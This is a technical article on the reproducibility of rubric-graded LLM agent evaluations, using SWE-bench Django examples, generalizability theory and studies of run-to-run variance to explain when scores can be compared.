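# Reproducibility of LLM Agent Evaluations When Rubrics and Prompts Change Between Runs

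## How an agent evaluation produces a score and what can change between runs

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. It works over several steps, using tools to read files, run commands or search the web. To evaluate an agent, evaluators give it a task and grade the result. A short program can do the grading when the task has one right answer. Many tasks have no single right answer, so evaluators often have a second language model grade the result against a list of criteria. The criteria, the instructions that accompany them and even the tasks can differ between runs of an evaluation, so the score can change even when the agent has not.

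### From a bug report to a number

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks from twelve Python projects, is based on a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. If a visitor enters an extremely large year in a form's date field, the page crashes instead of rejecting the date. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) discusses this bug as one of its cases. The task consists of the bug report and a copy of Django's code from just before the fix.

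The agent receives both. Its scaffold, the software around the model, supplies the instructions and tools, runs each command the model issues and returns the output. The agent might search the code for the date field, trigger the crash, edit a few lines and then try to trigger the crash again. At the end it submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says explicitly that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Changing the scaffold therefore changes the agent being evaluated, even if the model stays the same.

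SWE-bench Verified grades a patch with tests, and the patch succeeds only if it passes every test assigned to the task. That works as long as the tests exist, cover the bug and run. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, proposed a way to grade patches without running them, in order to pick the best of several attempts. Gerek and colleagues adapted the same method for measurement.

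Before anyone looks at a patch, a separate agent, the rubric generator, explores the project's code and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each name one property a correct patch should have. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria cover which files the patch changes, whether it does what the bug report asks, whether it causes collateral damage such as weakened tests, and how the changed code should behave when it runs. Gerek and colleagues' version doesn't give the generator the official fix. It provides only a target length based on the size of that fix: eight criteria plus one for every twelve changed lines, up to 60.

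Then comes the judge, a language model that grades the agent's output. It receives the bug report, the patch and the text of the criteria, and it marks each criterion as satisfied or not. It has no tools and cannot open the rest of the code. Gerek and colleagues also hide the weights from it, so that the weights cannot sway its verdicts. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the weight of all criteria:

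$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it satisfied and 0 if not. The result lies between 0 and 1. Gerek and colleagues interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch meets 80%, by weight, of the requirements the generator sampled for this task. Another sample of requirements could give a different score. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that the agent finished 80% of the job.

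### One patch, two scores

Suppose the agent fixes the Django bug by adding one more error type to the list the code already catches, so that the code handles an extremely large year like any other malformed date. The patch doesn't change or add any tests, but it reformats a dozen unrelated lines in the same file. Given the same bug report and code, two runs of a rubric generator might produce the following two rubrics, shortened to five criteria each to keep the arithmetic simple.

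| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An absurdly large year no longer crashes the page | 3 | satisfied |
| A | The form treats such a year like any other malformed date | 3 | satisfied |
| A | Valid dates give the same result as before | 2 | satisfied |
| A | The fix itself stays in the file that handles date fields | 1 | satisfied |
| A | The patch adds a test for the large year | 1 | not satisfied |
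| B | An absurdly large year no longer crashes the page | 3 | satisfied |
| B | The patch leaves the existing tests intact | 2 | satisfied |
| B | The patch adds a test for the large year | 2 | not satisfied |
| B | The patch leaves unrelated code alone | 2 | not satisfied |
| B | A line in the release notes describes the fix | 1 | not satisfied |

The two scores are:

$$S_A = \frac{3+3+2+1}{3+3+2+1+1} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.90 \qquad S_B = \frac{3+2}{3+2+2+2+1} = \frac{5}{10} = 0.50$$

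The judge made no mistake in either case, and the patch is identical. Of the 0.40 difference between the scores, 0.20 comes from the criterion about unrelated code and 0.10 from the criterion about release notes, neither of which is in rubric A. The remaining 0.10 comes from the criterion about the missing test, which is in both rubrics but has a weight of 1 in one and 2 in the other.

Both rubrics are reasonable. A maintainer who dislikes noisy patches would prefer B, and one who cares mostly about what the site's visitors experience would prefer A. The stricter criteria also resemble ones in published rubrics. One rubric printed by Raghavendra and colleagues includes a criterion for a new test that reproduces the bug, and another confines the edit to a thirteen-line range. A tighter instruction to the generator narrows the gap in scores a little. Gerek and colleagues tell theirs to give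 tests and changelog entries the lowest weight. Under that rule, the patch scores 5/9 on rubric B, about 0.56, still far below 0.90.

A wrong verdict from the judge could have moved the score as well, but the example needs none.

### What can change between runs

The rubric is only one of the moving parts. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who watch a benchmark score shift by a few percentage points and "have no idea why it changed". A bit of notation narrows the search. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function,

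$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the thing under judgment, $C$ is everything the judge receives along with it and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. A score can move because any of the three inputs to grading moved: the agent's work, the material around it or the judge itself.

The agent's work, $x$, can change between runs because a language model picks each next piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. An agent run twice on the Django bug may submit two different patches. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, because providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batching alone can alter an output, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The evaluator may also reword the agent's prompt, raise its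 reasoning effort (how much the model works through before it answers) or rent the same model from another provider, who may serve it at lower numerical precision or with less room for input. Files left over from one attempt can also change the starting point of the next, which is why Anthropic advises a clean environment for every attempt.

The test scenario can change between runs before the agent does anything. The Django bug report is a fixed text, but in tests of customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer, who may be impatient in one run and patient in the next. Some evaluations have a model invent the whole scenario for each run.

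Most of what evaluators now adapt is in $C$, which holds the rubric, the prompt with the judge's instructions for applying it, and any worked examples or reference answers. If one version of the prompt requires the patch to *show* that a criterion holds, and the next requires only that nothing in the patch *contradicts* it, the verdict on a criterion such as "valid dates give the same result as before" could change because of the wording alone. Examples can have a similar effect, since a judge that has just read three harshly graded patches may grade the fourth harshly too. A survey by You et al. also covers judges that collect their own evidence by running code or looking up documents, and two gradings by such a judge may rest on different evidence.

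The last component, $J$, is the judge model and its settings. The provider may release a new version, the evaluator may switch to a cheaper model, or someone may change the temperature or reasoning effort. Gerek and colleagues treat the judge's effort setting as part of the measuring instrument, just like the model.

An evaluation is adaptive if its rubric, prompt or test scenarios come from a procedure that can give different results on different runs. For example, a generator that writes two different rubrics for the same patch has changed the test. Variation in the agent's output alone, such as two different patches written for one fixed test, does not make an evaluation adaptive.

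### Shared, expert and generated rubrics

A benchmark-wide rubric applies the same criteria to every task. For coding, it might include "the patch fixes the reported problem" and "the patch leaves unrelated code alone", but it couldn't mention dates, because other tasks don't involve them. An expert or a model can write a task-specific rubric, which applies to only one task. An expert in Django might know that form code elsewhere depends on how the date field reports a bad value, and write a criterion for that. A rubric generator reads the code to find such dependencies.

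The three kinds of rubric differ in where the rubric comes from on a repeat run. The benchmark-wide list and the expert's list are saved in a file and stay the same until a person edits them. A generator writes a new list each time someone runs it, but an evaluator who saves a generated rubric and reuses it has one as fixed as any expert's. Papers also use the word "rubric" in slightly different ways. NAAIMES uses it for a set of scoring levels, each with its own requirements, while Gerek and colleagues use it for a checklist of yes-or-no criteria.

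*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces rubrics to education, where teachers used them to make the grounds for a mark explicit. Language-model judges first worked with criteria shared across a whole benchmark. Two examples from 2023 are MT-Bench, in which the judge gave one overall judgment of an answer, and G-Eval, which split quality into dimensions and scored each separately. By 2024, a method called TICK had a model turn each user's instruction into its own checklist. These were mostly tests of single answers to single prompts, and it was not yet usual to grade an agent working through a code base.

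Task-specific rubrics, both human-written and automatically generated, spread from 2025 on. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or almost ten for each. Chen and colleagues call the cost of such work prohibitive and the direct motive for automation. AdaRubric, which generates scoring dimensions for each agent task, appeared in 2026, as did a generator by Raghavendra and colleagues that reads code. By November 2026, Gerek and colleagues could produce a rubric for a typical coding task for about 25 cents and grade a patch against it for half a cent. At that price, evaluators can afford a new rubric for every run, but scores from different runs are then hard to compare. Rubrics also change because people revise their criteria as they read outputs.

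### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeat measurements made close together in time. For an agent evaluation, repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the evaluation with everything it controls held fixed. If a team grades the saved Django patch against rubric A five times in an afternoon, with one judge and one set of settings, and gets 0.90 each time, the result is repeatable. If one of those gradings gives a different verdict on whether the form treats the large year "like any other malformed date", a criterion of weight 3, the score drops to 0.60 and the result is not repeatable, even though the team changed nothing.

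Reproducibility is the agreement between results when someone repeats an evaluation under stated changes. In metrology, those changes include different locations and operators. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a university teaching page, describes a condition between repeatability and reproducibility, in which the same procedure is repeated in the same place but over a long time and perhaps with new operators or instruments. An evaluator who grades again a year later with an updated judge roughly meets this condition. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records that the ACM, the main society of computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, so the meaning of either word in a computing paper can depend on the paper's date.

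It is safer to state what changed between runs when calling an evaluation reproducible, because a score can be reproducible under one change and not under another. Suppose a second laboratory scores the same patch with rubric A, uses a judge from another company and also gets 0.90. The score is reproducible under a change of team and judge. If the laboratory then runs the rubric generator itself, gets rubric B and reports 0.50 for that patch, the score is not reproducible under a change of rubric.

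Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the systems tested and not how they were measured. Suppose a second agent's patch catches the same error, adds a test, leaves unrelated code alone and skips the release notes. Under rubric A it scores 1.00 against the first patch's 0.90, and under rubric B it scores 0.90 against 0.50. Both comparisons are sound, and the second agent scores higher in each. But if the first patch is graded with A and the second with B, they tie at 0.90 only because the rubrics differ. Gerek and colleagues therefore treat raw scores as comparable only among patches that share a rubric, and NAAIMES applies the same rule to criteria, rubrics and graders in general. NAAIMES is less strict about the agent's prompt. An evaluator who wants to know the best that each model can do may need a different prompt for each, while one who wants to test a particular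 prompt has to keep it constant.

Even when both agents are graded with the same rubric, the size of the gap between them can depend on which rubric is used. The second agent leads under both rubrics, but by 0.10 under A and 0.40 under B. Scores can also be repeatable without being comparable. A team could save rubric A for the first agent and rubric B for the second, grade both patches every day for a month, and get the same tie every time, but the tie would be meaningless because the patches were graded with different rubrics.

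## When two scores can be compared: the measurement theory

The first patch for the Django bug scored 0.90 on rubric A and 0.50 on rubric B, although the judge made no mistake on either. An evaluator has to define what a rubric score estimates before interpreting that gap.

### A rubric as a sample of requirements

Gerek and colleagues imagine a complete list of everything a task requires of a patch, limited to what a reader can check from the bug report and the patch alone. They call this list, which nobody ever writes out, the requirement population. Each requirement carries the weight that a maintainer who knows the project would give it. The true score of a patch, $S^*$, is the weighted share of requirements that the patch satisfies. A rubric is a sample of perhaps ten requirements from the list, and the patch's score on that rubric estimates $S^*$.

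The requirements come from the task, not from any one solution to it. In the Django case, the official fix returns the text "0-0-0" for an extremely large year, and the benchmark's tests require exactly that text, which isn't in the bug report. Thirteen of the fifteen patches that Gerek and colleagues examined only added the new error to the ones the code already caught. None of the fifteen passed the tests, yet nine of those thirteen scored 1.0 on the generated rubric. The text "0-0-0" doesn't belong in the requirement population, because a patch can be correct without returning it.

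A rubric score can differ from $S^*$ for two reasons. Item-sampling error occurs when the rubric leaves out requirements, adds demands that the task doesn't make, or gets the weights wrong. Rating error occurs when the judge is wrong about whether a criterion is satisfied.

Another Django task is a clear example of rating error. The task was to set a new default permission on uploaded files. Four patches make the same effective change to the settings and nothing else, and all four were scored with the same rubric. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24, so at least some of the verdicts must be wrong.

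*RubricBench* (2026) provides evidence on item-sampling error by comparing rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from high-level criteria that people had chosen. In one case, the user asked for a converter that no program could fully provide. The human rubric required the answer to say so. The model's rubric checked for particular libraries and a complete implementation, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case. More careful grading against that rubric would not have corrected the error.

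We can't tell from a low score alone which error caused it. Gerek and colleagues also graded the official fixes, each against the rubric for its own task. The fixes averaged 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. The rubrics may have been too strict, the judge may have made mistakes, or the official fixes may have real gaps.

### Generalizability theory from scratch

Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 as a method for estimating how much each source of error contributes to a score. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) explains it using the example of writing proficiency. A student's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as on how well the student writes.

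The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, which is students in Brennan's case and patches here. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the topic or the marker. For a patch, the facets are the rubric and the individual judgment (one call to the judge). The universe of admissible observations contains every condition the evaluator would accept in place of the one used.

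The theory then treats each score as a sum. For patch $p$, rubric $r$ and judgment $j$:

$$X_{prj} = \mu + a_p + b_r + c_{pr} + e_{prj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all patches and rubrics, $a_p$ is how far patch $p$ scores above or below that average, and $b_r$ is how much rubric $r$ raises or lowers scores in general. The interaction $c_{pr}$ is the further effect of rubric $r$ on patch $p$ in particular, and $e_{prj}$ is the noise in a single judgment.

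The two patches and two rubrics from the Django example are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Rubric A | Rubric B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Second patch | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |

Switching from A to B lowers the average score by 0.25, but the first patch loses 0.40 and the second loses 0.10. If B were simply stricter, each patch would lose 0.25. The interaction is the 0.15 by which each patch's loss differs from that average. It arises mainly because B has a criterion about unrelated code, which only the first patch violates. Both patches fail B's criterion about release notes, so that criterion lowers both scores equally.

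Four scores can't show how large these effects usually are. To measure that, an evaluator runs a generalizability study, or G study, which scores many patches under several rubrics for each task and repeats the judgment of every combination. The study estimates a variance component for each term in the sum: $\sigma_p^2$ for real differences between patches, $\sigma_r^2$ for rubric leniency, $\sigma_{pr}^2$ for the interaction and $\sigma_J^2$ for judgment noise. The judgments must be repeated because, with only one per combination, the interaction between a rubric and a patch can't be distinguished from judgment noise. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains this for the equivalent case of models and test questions.

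A decision study, or D study, uses the components to predict the error of a planned evaluation. Suppose the evaluator grades every patch on the same $n$ rubrics, with $m$ judgments on each. There are two kinds of error to predict:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\sigma_{pr}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nm} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{pr}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nm}$$

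Relative error can change the order of the patches. Absolute error also includes the leniency of the rubrics, which moves every score up or down together. An evaluator who only ranks patches on shared rubrics can ignore leniency, but it matters when applying a pass mark of 0.8 or comparing scores from different rubrics.

Dividing the real variance by the sum of the real variance and the error variance gives a coefficient between 0 and 1. Using relative error variance gives the generalizability coefficient, $E\rho^2 = \sigma_p^2/(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{relative}})$, and using absolute error variance gives the dependability coefficient, $\Phi$. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, calculates both from simulated data in which three language models rate 120 short texts by English learners, using four wordings of one rubric and five runs of each. A single rating has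 an $E\rho^2$ of 0.74 and a $\Phi$ of 0.67. Dependability is lower because some models and wordings produce higher ratings than others. The average rating ranges from 2.41 to 2.97 across the three models, on a 0-to-5 scale.

### More judgments or more rubrics

An evaluator with a fixed budget can grade a patch many times on one rubric or a few times on several. To compare the options, take a single patch and write the score from judgment $j$ on rubric $i$ as

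$$X_{ij} = \theta + R_i + J_{ij}$$

where $\theta$ is the patch's expected score over all the rubrics the generator could write, $R_i$ is the deviation due to rubric $i$, and $J_{ij}$ is the deviation due to that one judgment. With only one patch in view, leniency and interaction are indistinguishable, so $R_i$ contains both and its variance is $\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{pr}^2$. Assume that the deviations are independent and average out to zero. The mean over $n$ rubrics with $m$ judgments each is

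$$\bar{X} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i + \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} J_{ij}$$

The variance of an average of independent quantities is their variance divided by how many there are. There are $n$ rubric deviations but $nm$ judgment deviations, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nm}$$

The number of judgments per rubric, $m$, is not in the denominator of the first term. All the judgments on one rubric share the same $R_i$, so averaging fifteen of them leaves $R_i$ unchanged.

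Now assume a standard deviation of 0.08 for rubrics and 0.02 for judgments. These are round figures, though they are close to what Gerek and colleagues measured when they regenerated rubrics. Fifteen judgments on one rubric leave a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + \frac{0.02^2}{15}} \approx 0.080$$

and three rubrics with five judgments each leave

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{3} + \frac{0.02^2}{15}} \approx 0.046$$

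The table adds other designs and gives the cost per patch for each, based on the prices Gerek and colleagues reported of 25 cents for a rubric and half a cent for a judgment.

| Rubrics | Judgments on each | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.082 | $0.26 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.080 | $0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.048 | $0.77 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.046 | $0.83 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.021 | $3.83 |

Adding two rubrics cuts the error by about 40%, even with a single judgment on each, while adding fourteen judgments on the same rubric barely reduces it. An evaluator pays for a rubric once and can use it for every patch on that task, so extra rubrics are less expensive than they look in the table. For 100 patches, three rubrics with one judgment each cost $2.25, while one rubric with fifteen judgments costs $7.75 and is less precise.

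Kishore's simulation shows a similar pattern for prompts and models. Five runs of one configuration raise $E\rho^2$ only from 0.74 to 0.78, but four calls spread over two prompt wordings and two models raise it to 0.88.

These results depend on the assumed ratio. If judgments varied more than rubrics did, repeating judgments would be the better choice, at least until their contribution had shrunk to the size of the rubric term.

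### What a shared rubric cancels

Most evaluators care less about one patch's score than about the difference between two agents. Suppose each agent submits one patch and the evaluator grades both on rubric $r$. Leaving judgment noise aside, the difference is

$$X_{1r} - X_{2r} = (a_1 - a_2) + (c_{1r} - c_{2r})$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the leniency $b_r$, which is in both. The interaction remains, because a rubric that penalizes one patch in particular still does so when the other patch is graded on it too. In the Django example, grading both patches on the same rubric removes the shift between A and B, but the second patch's lead is still 0.10 under A and 0.40 under B, each 0.15 away from its average of 0.25.

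With $n$ rubrics and $m$ judgments on each, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{same rubrics: } \frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_{pr}^2 + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{m}\right) \qquad \text{separate rubrics: } \frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_{pr}^2 + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{m}\right)$$

How much a shared rubric helps therefore depends on how much of the rubric variance is leniency. Under the same assumed figures, with one rubric and five judgments per patch, the difference has a standard error of 0.114 if each patch has its own rubric. Sharing the rubric lowers that to 0.058 if three quarters of the rubric variance is leniency, but only to 0.099 if one quarter is. An evaluator can't learn this share from one patch or one rubric, so the G study has to cover several of each.

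Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, converts this kind of error into a minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. For the favorable case above it is about 0.11, so a smaller lead on a single task could easily be due to the choice of rubric. For four sets of questions scored by language-model judges, Anand found minimum detectable differences between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. The panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which probably made the minimum detectable differences somewhat too large.

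### What averaging over many tasks can and cannot do

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, and averaging greatly reduces the error if each task has its own rubric and the rubric errors are independent. With 100 tasks, one rubric per task and one judgment per rubric, the error falls from 0.082 to about 0.008. Rubrics that are unreliable on any single task can therefore give a fairly stable average. It is still hard to tell which tasks the agent handled badly, because each task's score is as uncertain as before. Evaluators also can't generalize the average to tasks outside the benchmark unless they account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks as well.

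The trouble is that the errors may have a common cause. One generator, with one prompt, usually writes all the rubrics. Suppose it habitually overvalues something that one agent does, such as adding long explanatory comments, and so gives that agent 0.05 too much on every task. Writing $B$ for this bias and $K$ for the number of tasks, the expected squared error of the agent's average is

$$B^2 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nm}\right)$$

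Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. With 10,000 tasks, the random part of the error would be below 0.001, but the agent would still score 0.05 too high. Adding more rubrics from the same generator doesn't help either, because they would all have the same bias. The bias would cancel in a comparison if it raised every agent's score equally, but not if it favors one agent's habits.

Larger samples can make error bars more misleading. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulates evaluations in which the prompt and the judge add their own errors. As the number of items grows, the usual 95% confidence interval narrows around a value shifted by those errors, so it contains the correct value less often.

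Anand derives the corresponding limit for judges. When a judge favors some systems over others, that error shrinks with the number of judges and not with the number of questions. With one judge and unlimited questions, the generalizability coefficient approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance due to judges favoring particular systems. For the benchmark MT-Bench, this ceiling is 0.798 across six current judges and 0.600 across the full panel of nine, so no number of questions gets a single judge past the conventional threshold of 0.8. The limit is much less of a problem when the judge picks the better of two answers. Anand found a ceiling of 0.986 for that format. The algebra is the same if one replaces the judge with a rubric generator, but Anand did not measure generators.

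Using several generators built on different models can remedy this only to the extent that their biases differ, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate primary school mathematics lessons from transcripts. The models' ratings correlated more closely with one another than with those of trained human raters. Combining the models, either by counting only unanimous votes or by weighting them by benchmark results, made the ratings agree less with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. That figure may not carry over to generated rubrics for code, because student learning is a noisy measure and people wrote the rating scales. But models that share much of their training data could well overlook the same requirements when they write rubrics too.

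### Performance on this rubric, or over all the rubrics a generator could write

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy have to account for which questions happened to be chosen.

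An evaluator may want to know how well a patch does on one particular rubric, or how well it would do on average over the rubrics that the generator could write. Generalizability theory treats the rubric as a fixed facet in the first case and a random facet in the second. Fifteen judgments on one rubric estimate performance on that rubric with an error of $0.02/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.005. The same fifteen judgments estimate average performance over the generator's rubrics with an error of 0.080.

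In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short answers to science questions so that the right verdict on every item of a ten-item checklist was known. A grader that never errs is right about all ten items. Zhu then applied a standard statistic that treats the ten items as a sample from a wider domain. It gave the same grader an accuracy of only 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark, and the shortfall came entirely from the choice of items.

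The appropriate quantity depends on the claim. A hospital that has adopted a rubric as its own standard needs to know how an agent performs on that rubric. If a developer uses a generated rubric to claim that one coding agent meets more of a task's requirements than another, the claim should also hold for other rubrics the generator might have written, but it may not. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a test of generated rubrics as training signals, two rubric-writing models scored 96% and 98% on one draw of rubrics, but across three draws the evidence no longer distinguished them.

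Averaging over possible rubrics requires deciding which rubrics can substitute for each other, and the literature is divided on this. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat a judge prompt with reordered rubric items as a new measuring instrument, and Kishore says the same of a prompt with an added criterion. By that standard, rubrics A and B are two instruments, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. Gerek and colleagues' idea of a rubric as a sample suggests instead that the instrument is the generator (the model and prompt that write the rubrics), and that A and B are two readings from it. This seems the better description when the generator writes a new rubric for every run. It also implies that changing the generator's model or prompt creates a new instrument, even if the rubrics look much the same.

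Neither quantity is $S^*$. The expected score over a generator's rubrics still contains whatever bias those rubrics share.

### Why a perfect repeat coefficient proves little

To show that a judge is reliable, evaluators often grade the same outputs twice and correlate the results. On a single rubric, the expected correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pr}^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pr}^2 + \sigma_J^2}$$

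The interaction $\sigma_{pr}^2$, which is error for anyone who wants to generalize beyond this rubric, counts here as signal. So does any mistake the judge makes consistently, such as overlooking reformatted lines in a patch every time. Stanford AIMS Lab compares such a judge to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. If the judgment noise $\sigma_J^2$ is zero, the coefficient is exactly 1, even if the rubric is bad and the verdicts are wrong.

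Kishore built this problem into the simulated data. Repeat runs of each configuration agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent, although the $E\rho^2$ of a single rating was 0.74. Kishore also made the simulated models add 0.23 points for each standard deviation increase in word count. The repeat runs, the generalizability coefficients and the overall agreement with human raters did not reveal this length bias. It showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with text length.

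Coefficients based on a single round of grading have a related weakness in that they can miss a judge's systematic errors. Zhu computed KR-20, which measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. Comparing the two sets of verdicts directly showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

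Raghavendra and colleagues took 100 criteria written by a strong model and had a judge grade each one five times. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 98% of them, compared with 91% for criteria from a weaker model. This is good evidence that clearly written criteria reduce judgment noise, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were correct or that the criteria were worth checking. Stored answers can also produce high agreement. When Anand first repeated each judgment, 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character, because the service that relayed the requests had saved the earlier answers and was returning them instead of calling the judge again.

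## Repeat runs with the rubric and prompts unchanged

An evaluator who rewrites a rubric and sees an agent's score rise by two points needs to know how often the score would rise that much on a rerun with nothing changed. A rerun can give a different score because the agent did different work or because the judge graded the same work differently. Researchers have measured these two effects separately.

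### Running the agent again

Grading with tests best isolates the variation that comes from the agent, because tests usually give the same patch the same result every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models from 2025 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one recommended for the model. They ran each of the twelve configurations on the full benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

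The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table shows half of the configurations.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean solved | Lowest run | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% | 1.4 |
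| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 1.1 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 60.6% | 66.6% | 1.6 |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread for any model in either scaffold. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points, so an evaluator who chooses it for repeatability may measure a worse agent than the one people use.

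Small differences early in a run can grow into different outcomes. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

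Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the average score does. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in a typical run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the result would vary between attempts for 37.4% of tasks.

To find out how many runs a comparison needs, they use a standard formula for the number of runs per agent:

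$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With 500 tasks and the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference requires 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference requires 36. With 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 45 runs of each agent.

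### What an intraclass correlation says

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues asked how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from the questions and how much from chance. They ran most agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's 165 validation questions call for reasoning and tool use, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents, and the researchers sampled 50 of the 824.

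Their statistic is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The variance between questions, $\sigma_b^2$, measures how much the agent's success rate differs from one question to another, and the variance within questions, $\sigma_w^2$, measures how much the result changes when the agent tries the same question again. An ICC of 1 means the agent always solves some questions and never solves the others. If the ICC is 0, the agent has the same chance on every question, so one run can't show which questions it finds hard.

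On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.304 and GPT-5 with web search had 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single runs of GPT-4o at this level are essentially unreliable. They also advise evaluators to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too.

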